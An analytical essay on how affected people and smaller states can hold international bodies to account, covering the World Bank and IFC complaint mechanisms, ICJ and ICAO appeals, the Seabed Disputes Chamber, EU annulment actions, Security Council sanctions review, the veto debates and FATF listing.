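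Management's argument is a serious one, because a complaints office should not hold an institution to a rule it never adopted, and it isn't obvious that a policy on environmental and social sustainability covers debt collection. The board has said it will consider whether to include debt collection when it next revises the policy. But the directors could have dealt with objections to the case much earlier. In July 2023 they gave themselves extra time to decide whether to overturn CAO's decision to investigate (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 2023), and the investigation went ahead. By rejecting the result after it went against the IFC, they made it look as though the policy's meaning depended on who won.

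The board called the plan exceptional and said it was acting even though the IFC had broken no policy. The complainants would therefore receive help as a favour, which the board need not repeat for anyone else. On Pettit's view, this leaves them dependent on the board's goodwill, even if the help is generous. By November 2026 only two families had accepted the help, and others told The World that they no longer trusted the IFC to treat them fairly.

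### One mechanism instead of three

The World Bank Group's boards had approved the merger of the Panel, the Dispute Resolution Service and CAO two weeks before the Cambodia decision. The World Bank (2026) said a single Independent Accountability Mechanism would be simpler for complainants and reduce fragmentation across the Group.

Some projects do involve more than one complaints office. At the Nachtigal dam in Cameroon, three offices with different rules, including the African Development Bank's, had to run a mediation together. When the World Bank and the IFC planned to finance a hydroelectric project in Bhutan, the board in Washington decided that the Panel would hear any complaints but under CAO's longer filing deadline. People living near that dam would have needed to know about this special decision to know where to complain and by when.

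The task force nevertheless found no crisis in the three offices and doubted that the merger was urgent. It also recommended a simple website covering all three, which could have removed some of the confusion at much lower risk. The stronger reason for merging is that the Group has already combined the staff who manage environmental and social risks. Without a merger, the same team may have to answer to separate offices under different rules.

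The new mechanism will investigate complaints, offer mediation and give advice. It will report directly to the boards, independently of management. The boards have promised "non-regression", meaning that its rules should be no weaker than the existing ones, but the rules are still to be written and there could be disputes over what counts as weaker. Unlike the Panel, for instance, CAO can make recommendations, so a common rule based on the Panel's practice would be weaker for people harmed by private projects.

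Civil-society groups objected to how the boards reached the decision and to what they left open. The public saw the task force's final report only after the boards had approved the merger. More than 50 groups asked for representatives on the committee choosing the new head, which CAO's policy had long required. Their fears grew after the Cambodia decision, which the Bank Information Center (2026) said made it possible to ignore any inconvenient finding.

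On 4 November the boards appointed Um Woo-chong, a former managing director general of the Asian Development Bank, as the first head. He takes office on 18 January 2027, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-ADB official Um Woo-chong named World Bank Group vice president* (2026). His independence will depend at least as much on the boards as on his background in development bank management, since the boards appointed him and can apparently still reject his investigators' findings.

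### How affected people fare on the five tests

A small group of villagers can complain to the Panel without a government's support, which few international procedures allow. The rules therefore give good access, but many of the people who need the Panel have never heard of it, and some cannot read its rules or use a computer. The Bank's detailed written policies also provide a good standard for judging complaints, as long as they apply. In Cambodia, however, the board that answers for the Bank also made the final decision on whether its policy applied.

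The Panel's investigators are fairly independent, and even some of the managers they investigate respect their work. The forum as a whole is less independent, because the Executive Directors approve the Bank's projects, authorise the Panel's investigations and decide what to do about its findings. They may therefore be judging the results of their own decisions.

Complaints to the Panel have changed projects and policies, and one helped stop the Arun III project. But filing a complaint does not suspend construction, and the Panel cannot award compensation. A family may wait years for new land even after the Panel finds in its favor.

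After the Cambodia case, security is the most worrying test. The board rejected a finding, suspended related cases and will approve the rules of the office that replaces CAO. Complainants also face danger at home. The Cambodian authorities charged Eang Vuthy with incitement while CAO was investigating the complaint his organisation had helped to file. No office in Washington can fully protect people from their own government, and people have less reason to risk complaining when the board may discard the office's findings.

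### How borrowing governments fare

Borrowing governments fail the access test because they cannot file a complaint. They cannot enforce the Bank's policies through the Panel, and no panel of investigators will hear their complaints that the Bank has unfairly withheld a loan or attached unreasonable conditions to it. They can be a party to mediation, but only after their residents have complained.

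Instead, governments have bargaining power. They can lobby through their Executive Director, refuse a site visit, negotiate over the action plan or turn down the loan. These tactics work best for countries like China or Brazil, which the Bank wants to keep as borrowers and which can often find money elsewhere. The Bank's immunity from most lawsuits also leaves smaller governments with few ways to challenge its decisions from outside, although some national courts give the IFC narrower immunity.

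Governments lack standing before the Panel partly by design. If a government could use the Panel to challenge a decision to stop funding a dam, it might be acting against the villagers who had complained. A separate procedure could avoid this by reviewing how the Bank treats its borrowers and letting affected residents take part. Nepal's government could then have asked whether the Bank had a good reason to withdraw from Arun III, and residents of the valley could have responded.

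## When can a state take an international body to court?

Nepal's government could not have sued the World Bank at the International Court of Justice (ICJ) for abandoning the Arun III dam, because only states can be parties to the Court's contentious cases. A court can review an international body's decision only if a treaty allows it. Most treaties don't, and none lets a state appeal against a decision of the UN Security Council. Smaller states have won some cases under the few treaties that do allow review.

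### Advisory opinions

In 1960 Liberia and Panama used an ICJ advisory opinion to overturn an election at the Inter-Governmental Maritime Consultative Organization, now the International Maritime Organization. Its founding treaty set up a Maritime Safety Committee of fourteen members, at least eight of which had to be "the largest ship-owning nations". When the organisation's Assembly first elected the committee, in January 1959, it chose neither Liberia, which had the third-largest registered fleet among the members, nor Panama, which had the eighth-largest.

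Foreigners owned most of these ships and had registered them in Liberia and Panama to save on taxes and wages. Several European shipping nations argued that a country doesn't own a ship just because the ship flies its flag. Four days after the election, the Assembly agreed to ask the ICJ whether it had set up the committee as the treaty required.

The ICJ's *Advisory Opinion of 8 June 1960* (1960) narrowed the question to whether the Assembly could lawfully leave out Liberia and Panama. The judges decided by nine votes to five that it could not. They took "largest" to mean registered tonnage, which anyone could look up, and held that the Assembly had to elect the eight countries with the most. A dissenting judge argued that an election implies a free choice, and that the Assembly had to judge for itself which countries had an important interest in maritime safety. If the treaty had asked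 for eight "leading maritime nations" instead, this view might well have won a majority.

The opinion did not bind the organisation, but the Assembly followed it. In April 1961 the Assembly dissolved the committee and elected a new one that included Liberia and Panama. It also confirmed what the old committee had done, so the opinion did not undo two years of safety work.

Liberia and Panama had advantages that other small states may lack. American companies owned many of the ships, the United States sided with the two countries, and the Assembly that had voted against them was willing to send the question to the Court. A body that expects to lose can decline to send the question, and the state cannot force it to do so.

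### Appeals from the civil-aviation council

The Chicago Convention of 1944, the main treaty on civil aviation, lets a state appeal to the ICJ without anyone's permission. Under Article 84, the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), made up of 36 member states, decides disputes between members about the convention. A member of the Council may not vote on its own dispute. The losing side has sixty days to appeal to the ICJ, or to arbitrators if both sides prefer. An appeal normally suspends the Council's decision until the Court rules. The main exception is a decision about whether an airline is following the convention, which stays in force during the appeal.

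ICAO is not a party to these appeals, so the appealing state still faces another state in court. But the judges can review and overturn ICAO's decision, which no court can do with a finding by the IAEA's Board.

The ICJ first heard such an appeal in a dispute between India and Pakistan. In February 1971, after hijackers took an Indian plane to Pakistan and blew it up, India closed its airspace to Pakistani aircraft. Pakistan then consisted of two parts on opposite sides of India, and its planes had to fly between them by way of Sri Lanka. Pakistan complained to the Council, which rejected India's objection that it had no jurisdiction. India appealed and lost by fourteen votes to two in August 1972. By then East Pakistan had become Bangladesh, so Pakistan no longer needed flights between two parts of the country.

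Qatar was in a similar position after June 2017, when Bahrain, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates closed their airspace to its aircraft. The four governments told the Council that the real dispute was about Qatar's alleged support for terrorism, which the Council had no power to judge. The Council rejected this argument in June 2018, and the four governments appealed to the ICJ. The Court dismissed both of their parallel appeals, and its *Summary of the Judgment of 14 July 2020* (2020) covers one of them. A political agreement ended the blockade in January 2021, before the Council had ruled on Qatar's complaint itself.

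In both disputes, the Court stopped a stronger party from blocking the weaker one's complaint. But the appeals also delayed the complaints, for two years in Qatar's case. Because an appeal suspends the decision being challenged, it helps whichever side has just lost, which here was the states that had closed their airspace.

The four governments also complained that the Council had voted by secret ballot, without deliberating or giving reasons. The Court thought this made no difference, because jurisdiction was a question of law that it could answer for itself. This approach is sensible for a legal question, but it would be much less satisfactory if the Council's decision depended on disputed evidence, because a state that never got a fair hearing on the facts would still need one.

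*The Flight MH17 Case and the Scope of the Appellate Jurisdiction* (Foysal, 2025) lists two further proceedings over Council decisions before the one on flight MH17. Iran brought the first after an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The two countries settled in 1996, and the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families. In the second, which began in 2025, Iran argues that the Council cannot hear a complaint about the Ukrainian airliner that Iranian forces shot down in 2020.

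### The appeal over flight MH17

On 17 July 2014 a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people on board. Australia and the Netherlands brought a case against Russia before the ICAO Council in March 2022. Russia stopped taking part in 2024, according to Kommersant. In May 2025 the Council found that Russia had broken the convention's ban on using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. ICAO says this was the first time the Council had decided the merits of a dispute between members.

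Russia appealed on 18 September 2025. It filed its full written argument on 29 June 2026, according to TASS's *ICAO chooses to simply rubber-stamp MH17 crash investigation*. Australia and the Netherlands reply next, and hearings follow, a Russian official said in RIA Novosti's *Россия будет добиваться отмены решения совета ИКАО по MH17* (2026). In November Russia's foreign ministry said that the appeal rested on nine legal, procedural and factual grounds and that the Council's decision was frozen in the meantime (Prime's *Россия в суде ООН намерена вскрыть предвзятость расследователей по MH17*, 2026).

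One ground of Russia's appeal to the International Court of Justice is that the Chicago Convention does not apply to armed conflict (The Moscow Times, *Russia files ICJ appeal over MH17 plane crash ruling*, 2025). Article 89 of the convention preserves the freedom of action of states affected by a war. Pezzano considers whether a state that started the war can rely on that article (*Can an aggressor invoke Article 89 of the Chicago Convention*, 2026).

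Russia also says that the Council's members are government representatives, not independent judges, and that they ruled without properly studying the evidence. It is right about the members, but its complaint about the evidence is weaker because it walked out of the proceedings where it could have contested that evidence. The governments behind the joint criminal investigation describe the Council's finding as a major step towards truth and justice (Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Statement by the Joint Investigation Team Member States*, 2026).

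Russia's appeal could matter a great deal to smaller states, because the ICJ will have to decide how far to re-examine facts found by a council of governments. If it examines the evidence afresh, a state with few allies on the Council could count on one independent hearing. If it largely accepts the Council's account, an appeal will mainly correct legal mistakes.

### A court above the Seabed Authority

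A state can sue one international body directly, the International Seabed Authority, which controls mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea lets any member bring a case against the Authority before the Seabed Disputes Chamber, a panel of eleven judges from the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) in Hamburg. The state can argue that the Authority has broken the convention's seabed rules, exceeded its jurisdiction or misused its powers. It needs no other member's support, and the Authority can't refuse to appear. The convention's parties elect the Tribunal's judges, who choose the Chamber's members from among themselves.

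Under Article 189, the Chamber cannot rule on how the Authority uses its discretion, substitute its judgement for the Authority's, or declare one of the Authority's general rules invalid. It can decide that the Authority broke the convention or a contract by applying a rule in a particular case, and it can award damages. If the Authority refused a small state's exploration plan on the grounds that the environmental risk was too high, the Chamber could not reassess the risk, but it could ask whether the Authority had actually refused the plan to punish the state for an awkward vote.

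A United Nations report from the treaty negotiations says the article clearly restrains the Chamber from questioning the Authority's discretionary powers. But if the Chamber could not review any decision that involved discretion, very little would be left to sue over. The legal scholar James Harrison argued in slides published by the International Seabed Authority (2022) that the article protects only discretion that the Authority uses in accordance with the convention.

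The judges had their first chance to decide in 2026, in cases brought by two mining companies. No state has sued the Authority. One of the companies, Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI), has an exploration contract with the Authority and is sponsored by Nauru, a Pacific state of about 12,000 people. Its parent, The Metals Company, had asked the United States in 2025 for approval to mine in international waters. The United States has never joined the convention. Terra Daily's *Deep-sea mining firm TMC sues international regulator* reports that many saw the request as an attempt to sidestep the Authority.

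The Authority's Council then ordered an inquiry into contractors that might be breaking their obligations. In March 2026 the Authority sent NORI three questions, including whether it had done or planned anything that might help someone take seabed minerals outside the convention. NORI asked about the legal basis for the questions and the procedure the Authority would follow. The chair of the commission running the inquiry replied that she could not answer while the commission was out of session, and the deadline for NORI's answers stayed the same. NORI sued on 5 June.

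In ITLOS's *Case Concerning an Inquiry by the International Seabed Authority* (2026), a unanimous order of 18 July, the Chamber held that the Authority has no discretion over whether to follow due process, rejecting its argument that asking questions was a matter for its discretion. The Chamber also rejected the argument that NORI was complaining too early because nothing had been decided yet. It reasoned that a party has to be heard while the decision is still open, because money may not make up for losing that chance. The Authority had to explain its procedure and its questions, and give NORI a reasonable time to answer.

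The Chamber did not suspend the inquiry, as NORI had asked. Hong (2026), in *Before Exploitation Begins*, thinks this struck a good balance, because the Authority could go on supervising its contractors while NORI got the information it needed. NORI had also seen that a broad suspension can hurt a complainant that needs the body to act. On 29 June the Chamber's president told both sides to do nothing that might undermine a later order. The Authority responded by advising its commission to stop work on NORI's application to extend its contract, which was due to expire on 22 July. The commission soon resumed work on the application, as NORI wanted, and the Council granted the extension two days before the contract would have expired.

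Nauru also took part in the case. The Authority asked the judges to withdraw Nauru's invitation at this stage, but they refused, and Nauru's vice-president spoke for thirty minutes. *ITLOS Seabed Disputes Chamber Grants Provisional Measures In Landmark Case* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, says the orders turned a power that had existed on paper since 1994 into a practical way to challenge the Authority early. That seems right for a company that can afford London barristers. But the Chamber has not yet decided the case itself and could still find that it has no jurisdiction.

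Members can also go to the Chamber before the Authority makes a decision. IMOA's *Section 4. The Authority*, a Philippine institute's copy of part of the convention, sets out the procedure. If a quarter of the members ask in writing whether a proposal before the Authority's Assembly is lawful, the Assembly must request an advisory opinion and postpone the vote until it arrives. The Authority has about 170 members, so a group of small states would need a little over forty signatures. The procedure partly makes up for the Chamber's inability to strike down a rule once the Authority has adopted it. But it doesn't apply to proposals before the Authority's 36-member Council, which makes many of the decisions that matter most to individual states.

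Nauru, a very small state, also used an advisory opinion to learn the limits of its risk before it had to face a claim. In 2010 it feared that sponsoring a mining company could expose it to ruinous claims for damage, so it proposed that the Council ask the Chamber how far sponsors were liable. The judges replied in 2011 that a sponsor is not liable for its contractor's damage if it has passed suitable laws and supervised the contractor properly.

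### Estonia against the European Commission

Member states of the European Union can ask its courts to annul an EU decision. A state has two months to bring the case, and it doesn't have to show that the decision affects it. It can argue that the institution that made the decision lacked the power to act, broke an essential procedural rule, infringed EU law or misused its powers. If the state wins, the decision is void and the institution must comply with the judgment. Unlike the Seabed Disputes Chamber, the EU courts can annul general rules as well as individual decisions.

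Estonia, which has about 1.3 million people, used this procedure in a dispute over carbon emissions. Under the EU's emissions trading system, each government had to plan how many tonnes of carbon dioxide its power plants and factories could emit from 2008 to 2012. Estonia proposed about 24.4 million tonnes a year. In May 2007 the European Commission, the EU's executive, cut this by almost half, to 12.7 million, and Estonia sued.

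The EU's lower court annulled the Commission's decision in September 2009. The law allowed the Commission to check and reject Estonia's plan, but the Commission had replaced Estonia's data with its own and set the limit itself. The judges thought the Commission had taken over a task that belonged to the member state. They also found that it had not examined part of the plan carefully enough. The Commission appealed, and the Court of Justice dismissed the appeal in March 2012.

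Estonia, a small state, clearly won its case against a much more powerful institution, but it did not get the 24.4 million tonnes. The judges could rule on what the Commission had no power to do, but they could not write Estonia's plan. The Commission rejected the plan again in December 2009, this time without setting the limit itself. When Estonia won the appeal, the five-year trading period had nine months left.

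Other international bodies would find this system hard to copy. EU members have agreed to obey the same court when they lose, and their own judges apply its rulings every day. Even so, they have largely excluded foreign and security policy from its jurisdiction. The IAEA's members also excluded findings about possible nuclear diversion from arbitration.

### National courts and immunity

A state or person that cannot use an international court might try a national one, but international organisations usually have immunity there. In the most important recent challenge to that immunity, *Jam v. International Finance Corporation*, Budha Ismail Jam and other fishermen and farmers from the Indian state of Gujarat sued the IFC in Washington. In 2008 the IFC agreed to lend $450 million for a coal-fired power plant near their homes. They said the plant had damaged their fishing grounds, air and groundwater,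 and that the IFC had failed to enforce its loan's environmental conditions. The IFC's complaints office had already criticised how the IFC handled the project.

American courts first dismissed the case because they thought the IFC had almost complete immunity. In February 2019 the US Supreme Court disagreed by seven votes to one. A 1945 law gives international organisations the "same immunity" as foreign governments, and the Court held that this means the immunity governments have now, not the broader immunity they had in 1945. People can sue foreign governments in the United States over some commercial activities, so they can also sue the IFC over some of its activities.

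The villagers still lost. When the case went back to the lower courts, the judges decided it was essentially about what had happened at the plant in India, not about commercial activity in the United States. An appeals court agreed in 2021, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case again in 2022, so no court ever decided whether the IFC had wronged the villagers.

The ruling helps governments even less, because the IFC's founding treaty bars member states from suing it in national courts. The UN's immunity comes from its own convention, not the 1945 law. Smaller states also have good reason to be wary of this route, because many of the largest organisations have their headquarters in the United States. Narrower immunity would often give American judges more power over bodies in which the United States already has the most votes.

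### The International Law Commission's draft guidelines

The International Law Commission is drafting guidelines for settling disputes that involve international organisations. The project dates from 2022, when the Commission appointed August Reinisch to lead it (report to the International Law Commission, 2024). Draft guideline 4 recommends that states and organisations settle their disputes in good faith and a spirit of cooperation, by whatever means suit the dispute. The next two guidelines encourage wider access to arbitration and courts, and require independent adjudicators and due process where those procedures exist.

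In May 2026 the drafters worked mostly on the guidelines on private parties. They disagreed about whether states "should" or "shall" respect an organisation's immunity and, as Fife describes, settled on "is to be respected". In return, they added a guideline telling organisations with immunity to try to resolve their disputes with private parties and to provide suitable ways of doing so. This goes somewhat further than the UN's existing promise, which covers only contracts and similar private-law claims.

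The drafters added that the choice of procedure should take account of any disparity between an organisation and a private party. The matching guideline on states does not mention disparity. The guidelines treat states and organisations more like equals, although a government facing the body that finances its budget may be as outmatched as a contractor with an unpaid bill. Because the guidelines are only recommendations, they would not give any state access to a court that it cannot use now.

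### How the courts do on the five tests

| Route | Access | Standard | Forum | Effect | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICJ advisory opinion | Only through an authorised organ | Usually the body's own treaty | Independent | Usually not binding | A majority can decline to ask |
| Appeal from the ICAO Council | Any party to the dispute | The Chicago Convention | Independent on appeal | Binding, and usually suspends the decision | No member can block an appeal |
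| Seabed Disputes Chamber | Any member | The convention, rules and contracts, but not the merits of discretion | Independent | Binding, with interim orders | No member can block a case, but a state can stay outside the convention |
| EU annulment action | Any member | EU law | Independent | Annuls the decision; judges may suspend it earlier | Members would all have to agree to abolish it |
| US courts, for the IFC | Closed to member states | National law | Independent of the IFC, but part of one state | Damages or an order, if immunity does not apply | Congress can change the law on immunity |

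The EU's procedure is the strongest, but the Seabed Disputes Chamber is probably the better model for a worldwide body. The Authority's members include rich and poor states with little else in common, and all of them have accepted that the Chamber can review its conduct. The Chamber can also act quickly. NORI got an order 43 days after suing, while Liberia and Panama waited more than two years for their seats.

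These courts are also better protected than the WTO's Appellate Body. States elect the judges of the ICJ and ITLOS, so no single government can keep a seat vacant. EU governments must agree unanimously on judges for the EU's court, but a judge whose term has ended stays until a successor takes over. If the Appellate Body had followed that rule, the United States could have blocked new members but could not have closed it.

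Courts help a state much less when it disputes a body's judgement than when it disputes the body's reading of the rules. Liberia and Panama won because the treaty specified whom the Assembly had to elect, and Estonia won because the Commission set a limit it had no power to set. NORI won an explanation and time to answer, but the Authority can still find against it. When a treaty gives a body wide discretion, a smaller state therefore has little to argue in court beyond whether the body followed a fair procedure and stayed within its powers.

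## What recourse exists against bodies that coerce without a court above them?

Estonia and NORI could take their complaints to judges, but a state has no such right against the UN Security Council, which can order every UN member to cut off flights, trade or banking with a country. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), a group of governments that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, has no founding treaty, but it can drive investors away from a country by putting it on a list. Both bodies acquired the power to coerce first and added what review they have later.

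### Why the Council's orders override other treaties

The UN Security Council has fifteen members. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent members, and each can veto any non-procedural decision. The General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. Once the Council determines that something threatens international peace, it can impose sanctions or authorise force. The UN Charter doesn't define such a threat, so the Council has very wide discretion in deciding what counts as one, for example when the IAEA's Board reports a state to it.

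Under Article 25 of the UN Charter, member states must carry out the Security Council's decisions. Under Article 103, their Charter duties prevail over their duties under any other international agreement. Without this rule, a government could ignore an arms embargo by citing a sales treaty with the target. But the rule also means that a state cannot rely on another treaty, or on the court that treaty provides, to resist the Council.

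Libya sought recourse after the Lockerbie bombing, which destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Scotland in December 1988 and killed 270 people. In November 1991 Scottish prosecutors charged two Libyans, and the British and American governments demanded that Libya hand them over. Libya replied that the Montreal Convention, a 1971 treaty on attacks against civil aircraft, let it prosecute the men itself. In January 1992 the UN Security Council urged Libya to respond fully to the demands. On 3 March Libya sued both governments at the International Court of Justice (ICJ) under the convention, and asked for an interim order to stop them from coercing it into handing the men over.

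The hearings ended on 28 March. Three days later the Council ordered Libya to comply and imposed an arms embargo and a ban on flights. The vote was ten to none with five abstentions, and Britain and the United States both took part. The UN Security Council (1992) also called on all states, even those outside the UN, to apply the sanctions regardless of any earlier treaty, contract or licence.

In the International Court of Justice's *Questions of Interpretation and Application of the 1971 Montreal Convention* (1992), Libya argued that neither the Court nor the Security Council ranked above the other, and that the Council had declared a threat to peace as a pretext for avoiding the convention. On 14 April, the judges refused Libya's request for an interim order by eleven votes to five. They held that the duty to obey the Council appeared to cover its new resolution and that, under Article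 103 of the UN Charter, this duty prevailed over the convention. They also found that an interim order would probably impair rights that the resolution seemed to give Britain. The judges stressed that they had not definitively settled the resolution's legal effect.

It is unclear whether the Court thought it could ever overrule the Council. Thomas Franck, an American legal scholar, argued that the judges had "rather softly" assumed a power of review, since they denied relief without declaring that no court may question a Council decision. That is a fair reading, but a power that the judges only implied and did not use is little help to a state under sanctions.

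Libya did better in February 1998, when the Court decided by thirteen votes to three that it had jurisdiction over the case against Britain. The judges rejected Britain's argument that the Council's resolutions had made the case inadmissible, because Libya had sued before the Council imposed anything binding. They left the effect of the sanctions resolutions for the full trial, which never took place.

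By then other governments were tiring of the sanctions. In June 1998 the Organisation of African Unity announced that its members would stop enforcing the flight ban from September unless Britain and the United States accepted a trial in a neutral country. In August the two governments proposed a trial in the Netherlands under Scottish law, which they had long refused. The OAU's threat probably helped change their position, and the ICJ's judgment and pressure from the victims' families may have too. Libya handed over the suspects in April 1999, and the Council suspended the sanctions.

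The Security Council did not formally lift the sanctions on Libya until September 2003, after Libya had accepted responsibility for its officials' actions and agreed to pay compensation. Under the 1992 resolution, the sanctions stayed in place until the Council decided that Libya had complied. Any permanent member could veto that decision, so either the United States or the United Kingdom, Libya's accusers, could have kept the sanctions going alone. Libya and the two governments also ended their court cases in September 2003.

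### When members disagree about whether sanctions exist

The lack of a court above the Council is a problem even for states that want to obey it. Britain, France and Germany say they restored UN sanctions on Iran in 2025, using a "snapback" procedure in the 2015 nuclear deal. Russia and China say the procedure was invalid and the sanctions ended for good on 18 October 2025. On 17 September 2026 they vetoed an American draft to keep a panel of experts monitoring the sanctions, though eleven members voted for it, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026).

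After the vote, Britain's ambassador said the sanctions still bound every UN member. A small country that trades with Iran therefore gets opposite instructions from different permanent members. It can't get an answer from the Council's Iran committee, which has no chair and is not operating. The General Assembly could ask the ICJ for an advisory opinion, but the country would need a majority of the Assembly to support the request.

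### From no hearing to an Ombudsperson

The Council started its list of people and groups linked to the Taliban and al-Qaida in 1999, and the list grew quickly after the attacks of 11 September 2001. A government proposed a name to a committee of all fifteen Council members, and if no member objected, every country had to freeze that person's assets and stop them from travelling. The committee gave the person no warning, evidence or hearing. Only a government could ask the committee to remove a name, and any committee member could block the request.

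A listed person's prospects therefore depended heavily on their government. In November 2001 the committee listed three Swedish citizens of Somali origin who worked with a money-transfer network. Sweden took up their case with the United States, and the committee removed two of them from the list in August 2002. Someone with a weaker or hostile government could expect much less help.

Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman whom the committee listed in October 2001, went to court instead. He could not sue the UN, so he challenged the European Union regulation that froze his assets in Europe. The EU's lower court ruled against him in 2005, partly because of Article 103. In September 2008 the Court of Justice reversed that ruling. It held that EU legislation had to respect the EU's own basic rights despite the Charter's priority over other treaties, and that the EU had violated Kadi's rights to a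 hearing and to effective judicial protection. The court annulled the regulation as it applied to him, but gave the EU three months to repair it before the annulment took effect.

The EU sent Kadi a short summary of the accusations and kept his assets frozen. He sued again and won in 2010. The Court of Justice dismissed the final appeals in July 2013, holding that the authorities had to support at least one of their reasons with evidence and had not done so. The UN committee had already removed him from the list in October 2012, eleven years after adding him.

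Kadi's victory meant that European judges might order their governments to release assets that the Charter required them to freeze. It also strengthened a campaign by a group of like-minded states, including Switzerland, Sweden, Denmark, Liechtenstein, Costa Rica and the much larger Germany. They had paid for studies of the sanctions lists and proposed that independent experts review the lists. The permanent members would not accept a body that could overrule the Council. As a compromise, the Council created an Ombudsperson in December 2009, while Austria was chairing the sanctions committee.

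The first Ombudsperson, the Canadian judge Kimberly Prost, could at first only gather information and set out the arguments. Any committee member could still keep a name on the list. In June 2011 the Council changed the rule, and a request now goes through these steps:

1. A listed person or group applies directly to the Ombudsperson, without needing a government's support.
2. The Ombudsperson spends about four months collecting information from governments, and then about two months questioning the applicant and passing on their answers.
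3. The Ombudsperson reports to the committee on whether there is now a reasonable and credible basis for the listing, and recommends keeping or removing the name.
4. If the recommendation is removal, it takes effect sixty days after the committee finishes considering the report, unless all fifteen members agree to keep the name.
5. If they don't all agree, any member can have the question sent to the Council, which has sixty days to decide. The sanctions continue in the meantime.

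This resembles the WTO's negative consensus rule, since a single opponent in the committee can no longer block the result. A permanent member would regain its veto if the case reached the Council. But in the office's first decade, no case did, and the committee never unanimously rejected a recommendation to remove a name.

By early 2024 the committee had decided 100 cases after a full review, removing the name in 70 and keeping it in 30 (Office of the Ombudsperson, 2024). The 70 removals lifted sanctions on 65 people and 28 organisations. A later report counts four pending cases and 108 completed ones, including some that ended without a full review (Office of the Ombudsperson, 2024).

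Applicants have become less successful. They won 57 of the first 74 fully reviewed cases, or 77 percent (Office of the Ombudsperson, 2018). Comparing those figures with later totals (Office of the Ombudsperson, 2021) shows that they won eight of the next fourteen and five of the twelve after that. This could have happened without the office becoming stricter. The people with the weakest cases against them probably applied early, and governments may have taken more care over new listings once they knew that someone would check them.

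The Ombudsperson's mandate covers only the list for al-Qaida and Islamic State. People listed under the Council's other sanctions, such as those on North Korea or South Sudan, must apply to a UN office called the Focal Point. In 2024 the Council let that office gather information and talk to applicants, but not recommend taking them off the list. The Ombudsperson also depends on governments for secret evidence and on the Council to renew the mandate. Daniel Kipfer Fasciati, a Swiss judge, resigned as Ombudsperson in 2021 over what he saw as the post's lack of institutional independence.

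A state under sanctions cannot use the Ombudsperson. If Libya's situation arose again today, a Libyan bank on the al-Qaida list could ask for an independent review of its listing, but Libya could not ask for a review of the flight ban.

### A debate after every veto

Smaller states have also tried to make permanent members answer for their vetoes. They could not abolish the veto without every permanent member ratifying the change. When small and medium-sized countries resisted the veto at the UN's founding conference in 1945, the American senator Tom Connally told them they would be tearing up the Charter, and tore up his own copy.

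In 2012 Costa Rica, Jordan, Liechtenstein, Singapore and Switzerland proposed that permanent members explain their vetoes to all UN members. Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026) recounts that they withdrew the draft after the UN's top lawyer advised that it needed a two-thirds majority and the permanent members strongly opposed it. Liechtenstein later made a simpler proposal, which the General Assembly adopted by consensus in April 2022. France, Britain and the United States co-sponsored the resolution, perhaps because Russia had just vetoed a resolution on its invasion of Ukraine.

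The Assembly's president must now call a debate within ten working days of any veto, unless the Assembly is already discussing the situation in an emergency session. The vetoing state may speak first but has no legal duty to explain itself. Security Council Report notes that every permanent member that cast a veto up to the end of 2025 chose to speak, so in practice the resolution works as a duty to give reasons.

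By the end of August 2026, permanent members had used the veto on 20 occasions since the resolution. Fourteen each led to one of these debates, and emergency sessions dealt with the other six, according to United Nations University's *The Veto Initiative* (2024, since updated). The Assembly adopted no resolution in any of the fourteen debates. It held a fifteenth, about the Iran panel, on 1 October (Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026)).

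The next debate followed Russia's veto on 30 October of an American draft resolution on Western Sahara. Morocco controls most of the territory, whose independence movement, the Polisario Front, wants a referendum. The American draft, which won eleven votes, would have made autonomy under Moroccan sovereignty the only basis for talks. A Russian draft to extend the UN's peacekeeping mission unchanged won only three votes (The Rio Times, *Russia Faces UN Assembly Over Sahara Veto*). The mission's mandate ran out the day after the veto, after 35 years (Lederer 2026, *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated*).

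Russia told the Assembly on 10 November that the American text had marginalised Polisario (Europa Press' *Rusia defiende su veto a la resolución de EEUU sobre el Sáhara* (2026)). The debate put Russia's reasons on record but could not restore the mission. Gaston (2026), in *Beyond the Veto*, argues that the Assembly should use its own powers to preserve some of the mission's work. The Assembly has occasionally done something similar, as in 2016, when it set up an office to collect evidence of crimes in Syria after repeated vetoes in the Council.

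There is little sign that having to explain a veto deters anyone from casting one. Vetoes blocked seven draft resolutions in the Council in 2024, the most since 1986, and the Assembly's president said in March 2025 that vetoes had become more frequent since 2022 (United Nations (2025)). But the Council also had more wars to disagree about, and we can't know how many vetoes there would have been without the debates.

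The resolution has a more basic limitation for a state under sanctions, because it requires the Assembly to debate a veto but not the adoption of sanctions. If it had existed in 1992, the Assembly would have had no duty to discuss the flight ban on Libya, since nobody vetoed it.

### How FATF lists a country that isn't a member

The G7 governments founded FATF in 1989. It has about forty members, mostly large or rich economies, along with two regional organisations. In 2000 and 2001 it named 23 countries and territories as "non-cooperative", including Nauru, Dominica and the Marshall Islands. None was a member. FATF has since listed members too, such as Turkey and South Africa. Most non-member countries now belong to one of nine regional bodies that apply its standards.

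A non-member usually comes under review after a poor evaluation by its regional body. The evaluators grade its laws against FATF's forty recommendations and judge how well the system works in eleven areas. A FATF member can also nominate a country that it considers a risk. The country normally gets a year to improve. If FATF's members are still dissatisfied, they agree on an action plan with its government and put the country on the "grey list" of places under increased monitoring. FATF also keeps a much shorter "black list", which has long included Iran and North Korea, and calls for countermeasures against the countries on it.

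FATF cannot fine anyone. It asks banks to consider a country's grey-listing when they assess risk, not to apply stricter checks to every customer from that country. Many banks then ask these customers for more documents, charge them more or drop them. The EU also adds most listed countries to its own list, which obliges European banks to make extra checks.

### What a listing costs

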